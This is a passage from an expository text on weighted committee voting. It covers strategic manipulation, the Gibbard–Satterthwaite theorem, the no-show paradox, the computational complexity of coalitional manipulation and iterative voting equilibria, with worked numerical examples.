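| Rule | Honest winner | Who can gain alone | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a | Group 2, by voting for c | c |
| Plurality | a | Group 3, by voting for b | b |
| Either runoff rule | b | Group 1, by ranking d first | d |
| Borda | d | Group 2, by swapping b and c | c |
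| Borda | d | Group 3, by swapping d and b | c |
| Copeland | c | Nobody | – |

Copeland's rule is safe from strategic voting here, but not in general. Suppose the three groups choose between three candidates and their true rankings are abc, bca and cab. The majority preferences form a cycle, and candidate a wins the alphabetical tie-break. If group 2 submits cba instead, c becomes the Condorcet winner, and the group gets its second choice instead of its last.

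Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three alternatives can win, every voting rule without a dictator gives some voter an opportunity to manipulate at some profile. The theorem covers rules that treat voters unequally, so adjusting the weights doesn't prevent manipulation unless it creates a dictator. With m alternatives, a dictator needs more than half of the votes under plurality and more than (m − 1)/m of them under Borda.

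The condition about three possible winners matters because when a committee chooses between two alternatives by simple majority, no voter can gain by voting against the one it prefers, whatever the weights.

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007), in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, mention two ways around the theorem. A committee could draw one vote at random and let its owner decide, but Gibbard showed that preventing manipulation requires almost this much randomness. Some rules are also safe from manipulation if preferences follow a simple pattern, such as when each member ranks budgets by their distance from the member's own ideal amount. But the designer of a rule can seldom be sure that preferences will follow such a pattern.

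### Manipulation and influence

Nitzan (1985), Kelly (1993), Aleskerov and Kurbanov (1999) and Smith (1999) measured how often voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. The influence index counts every change that alters the winner, whether or not the voter gains. Kurz and colleagues note that Nitzan also counted arbitrary changes, but only for the electorate as a whole.

The voter with the most swings may have no profitable ones. In the plurality committee with weights (6,5,3) and three alternatives, this is true of voter 1, which has 576 swings. Its favourite already wins unless the other two voters agree on a rival, in which case voter 1 cannot change the winner. Voter 2 has 384 swings, of which 48 are profitable and the other 336 would give it a worse winner.

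One can also count the profiles, out of 216, at which each voter could gain by misreporting:

| Rule | Voter 1 (6 votes) | Voter 2 (5 votes) | Voter 3 (3 votes) | At least one voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Runoff | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Copeland | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Borda | 36 | 30 | 12 | 72 |

Borda is the most transparent of these rules, but also the easiest to manipulate in this committee. Under Borda, at least one voter can gain by voting strategically in a third of all profiles, and the largest voter can do so most often. Only the two smaller voters ever have this opportunity under plurality, and only the two larger ones have it under a runoff.

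### The no-show paradox

Under some rules, a voter can also be worse off with more votes. Suppose the hiring committee chooses between three candidates by plurality runoff, and its groups, with 6, 5 and 3 votes, rank them cab, bca and abc. Candidates c and b advance, and b, group 3's second choice, wins the runoff by 8 to 6 with that group's support. If group 3 had 6 votes instead of 3, its favourite, a, would advance in place of b and lose by 11 to 6 to c, the group's last choice.

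This is called the *no-show paradox* because the voter would do better by casting fewer votes. An extra vote has the same effect as an extra ballot with the same ranking, so, as Kurz and colleagues note, more weight can hurt a voter exactly when the underlying rule has this paradox.

Under scoring rules, extra votes can't harm the voter who gains them. If x wins and a voter gains votes, each new vote gives x at least as many points as any alternative the voter ranks lower. None of those alternatives can overtake x, so any new winner must be one the voter prefers to x.

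Copeland does have it. Take four voters with these rankings:

| Voter | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | eadbc |
| 2 | 2 | bdcea |
| 3 | 1 | adbce |
| 4 | 1, later 3 | cabed |

When voter 4 has one vote, a wins because it beats b, c and d, while no other alternative has more than two pairwise wins. Giving voter 4 two more votes reverses two of the ten pairwise results. Alternative c now beats a, and b beats d, each by 5 to 4 after losing by 4 to 3. Alternative b therefore wins, with three pairwise wins to a's two. Voter 4 ranks a second and b third, so it is worse off with three votes than with one. Neither outcome involves a tie.

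Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner suffers from the no-show paradox if there are at least four alternatives and at least 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the number of voters to 12. They translated the question into a logical formula and used a program to determine whether it could be true. For four alternatives and up to 11 voters, the program constructed a rule that elects Condorcet winners and avoids the paradox. Moulin had already shown that with three alternatives, the maximin rule with alphabetical tie-breaking avoids the paradox for any number of voters.

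Brandt and colleagues conclude that small committees need not worry about the paradox. This is less reassuring for weighted committees, because the limit of 11 applies to ballots, and the hiring committee has 14 ballots with only three voters. The choice of Condorcet rule also matters. With four alternatives, every version of maximin is subject to the paradox when there are seven or more ballots, and every version of the Kemeny–Young rule is when there are four or more.

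### How hard it is to find a manipulation

Even if manipulation is always possible, it may be harder to work out when allies have unequal votes. A single voter who knows everyone else's vote can try every ranking, of which there are 6 for three alternatives and 120 for five. Allies with equal votes can also manipulate easily when there are few alternatives, because only the number of allies who submit each ranking matters. With unequal votes, it matters which ally submits which ranking, so there are more combinations to try.

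Conitzer and colleagues use this to construct hard cases. Here is a small example of their construction for instant runoff. Voters outside the group of allies cast 17 votes for the ranking bca, 12 for abc and 12 for cab. Three allies with 6, 4 and 2 votes want c to win. If all three rank c first, a is eliminated with 12 votes, which pass to b, and b beats c by 29 to 24. To eliminate b instead, the allies must give a and c at least 18 first places each. Both have 12 without the allies, so the allies must split their 12 votes evenly. The ally with 6 votes therefore submits acb, and the other two rank c first. Now b is eliminated with 17 votes, which pass to c, and c beats a by 35 to 18.

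Allies with 8, 2 and 2 votes could not do this, because they cannot form two groups with equal votes. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is the *partition problem*, which is NP-complete, so no method solves every case quickly unless P = NP. Manipulation by weighted allies is at least as hard.

Conitzer and colleagues determined how many alternatives each rule needs before the allies' problem becomes hard in this sense:

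| Rule | To make a chosen alternative win | To stop a chosen alternative from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | never hard | never hard |
| Borda, antiplurality | 3 | never hard |
| Copeland, maximin | 4 | never hard |
| Plurality runoff, instant runoff | 3 | 3 |

Plurality is easy because the allies only have to check whether their candidate wins if they all vote for it. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) later showed that the Schulze rule is also always easy, for either goal. For Borda with many alternatives, *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) examines two allies facing two other voters, one of them weighted. It conjectures that the difficulty depends on how the allies' total weight compares with their opponents'.

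These results offer real committees little protection against strategic voting. The nine allied directors on the IMF's Board in 2018 could submit 6⁹, or about 10 million, combinations of rankings of three candidates, which a computer can check quickly. Conitzer and colleagues also stress that NP-completeness concerns the worst cases and that most cases may be easy. Not knowing the other votes is a better obstacle, and they prove that even a single weighted voter then faces a hard problem under every rule in the table except plurality.

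### Voting equilibria

If one group in the hiring committee can manipulate, the others may respond. Groups 2 and 3 both want to stop a from winning under plurality, but each would prefer the other to switch its vote. If both switch at once, group 2 votes for c and group 3 for b, and a still wins with 6 votes to 5 for c and 3 for b.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no voter can get a winner it prefers by changing its own vote alone. In this committee, any of the five candidates can win in equilibrium. If groups 2 and 3 both vote for b, neither gains by switching its vote, since a would then win. The same is true if they both vote for c, d or e. A unanimous vote for a is also an equilibrium, because no group can overturn it alone.

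Weights in the same equivalence class have the same equilibria, because they produce the same winner from every combination of ballots. The equilibria just described would be the same if the groups had 49, 48 and 3 votes.

We can narrow down the possibilities by ruling out votes that are never better than some other vote and sometimes worse, then repeating this with the votes that remain. In the hiring committee, group 1 then votes for a and neither of the other groups does, but b, c, d and e can all still win. Kurz and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Buenrostro, Dhillon and Vida on when this procedure settles the outcome under scoring rules.

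Another approach is to let voters change their votes one at a time. Under a runoff, group 1 would first switch from a to d, making d win instead of b. Group 2 could respond by voting for c, which then has a majority of 8 votes. After that, nobody can gain by changing their vote, and c, the Condorcet winner, is elected.

Such a process may never end if voters have unequal weights. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016), in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, prove that under plurality with equal votes and alphabetical tie-breaking, it always ends if each voter who makes a change votes for the new winner. They also give an example with weights in which it can go on forever. Three voters have 1, 2 and 3 votes and the rankings cdba, bcad and abcd. Other people's votes, which never change, give b one vote, c two and d three. Starting from honest votes, each of the following changes is the best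 available to the voter who makes it:

| Change | Votes for a, b, c, d | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a |
| Voter 1 switches to d | 3, 3, 2, 4 | d |
| Voter 2 switches to c | 3, 1, 4, 4 | c |
| Voter 3 switches to b | 0, 4, 4, 4 | b |
| Voter 1 returns to c | 0, 4, 5, 3 | c |
| Voter 2 returns to b | 0, 6, 3, 3 | b |
| Voter 3 returns to a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a |

The last step restores the honest votes, and the cycle can begin again. With equal votes, the winner's total never falls if voters start honestly and follow the same restriction. Here it drops from 6 to 3 when voter 3 moves all its votes at once. If all three voted for b, nobody could gain by changing their vote alone, so an equilibrium exists, but these changes never reach it. Meir and colleagues prove that two weighted voters always eventually stop changing their votes, even if others cast fixed votes.

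### Influence when voters are strategic

Measuring the influence of strategic voters requires knowing which alternative wins under each profile of true preferences. This is manageable for the plurality committee with weights (6,5,3) and three alternatives. Suppose the voters know one another's rankings, start by voting honestly, and then one at a time change their votes if that produces a winner they prefer.

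Votes then change only if all three voters have different favourites and voter 2 or voter 3 ranks voter 1's favourite last. That voter switches to the other's favourite, which wins. If both rank voter 1's favourite last, the result depends on who gives way. The table assumes that it is always the same voter:

| | Voter 1 | Voter who gives way | Voter who holds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, honest voting | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
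| Influence, strategic voting | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Favourite wins, honest voting | 78% | 56% | 56% |
| Favourite wins, strategic voting | 61% | 61% | 67% |

Under plurality, the largest of three voters has an advantage because the other two split their votes. If those two vote strategically and know each other's preferences, they can avoid splitting their votes, and the largest voter loses its entire advantage and even ends up with the least influence. Recommending plurality to the largest voter is therefore sound only if the others vote honestly or know little about each other.

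With more voters, there are more equilibria, and influence values can differ between them. Finding out which equilibria voters would reach is also hard. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) cites a proof that deciding whether voters can reach a given equilibrium by changing their votes one at a time is NP-complete. Kurz and colleagues cite Laurent Bouton's 2013 theory of strategic voting in runoffs as an example of how hard it is to determine equilibria.

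At a workshop in Zurich in June 2022, Napel presented joint work on how weights and voting rules affect manipulation. The abstract, *Influence, Success and Manipulation in Weighted Committee Voting*, describes the research question but gives no results, and no published study of it appears to have followed.
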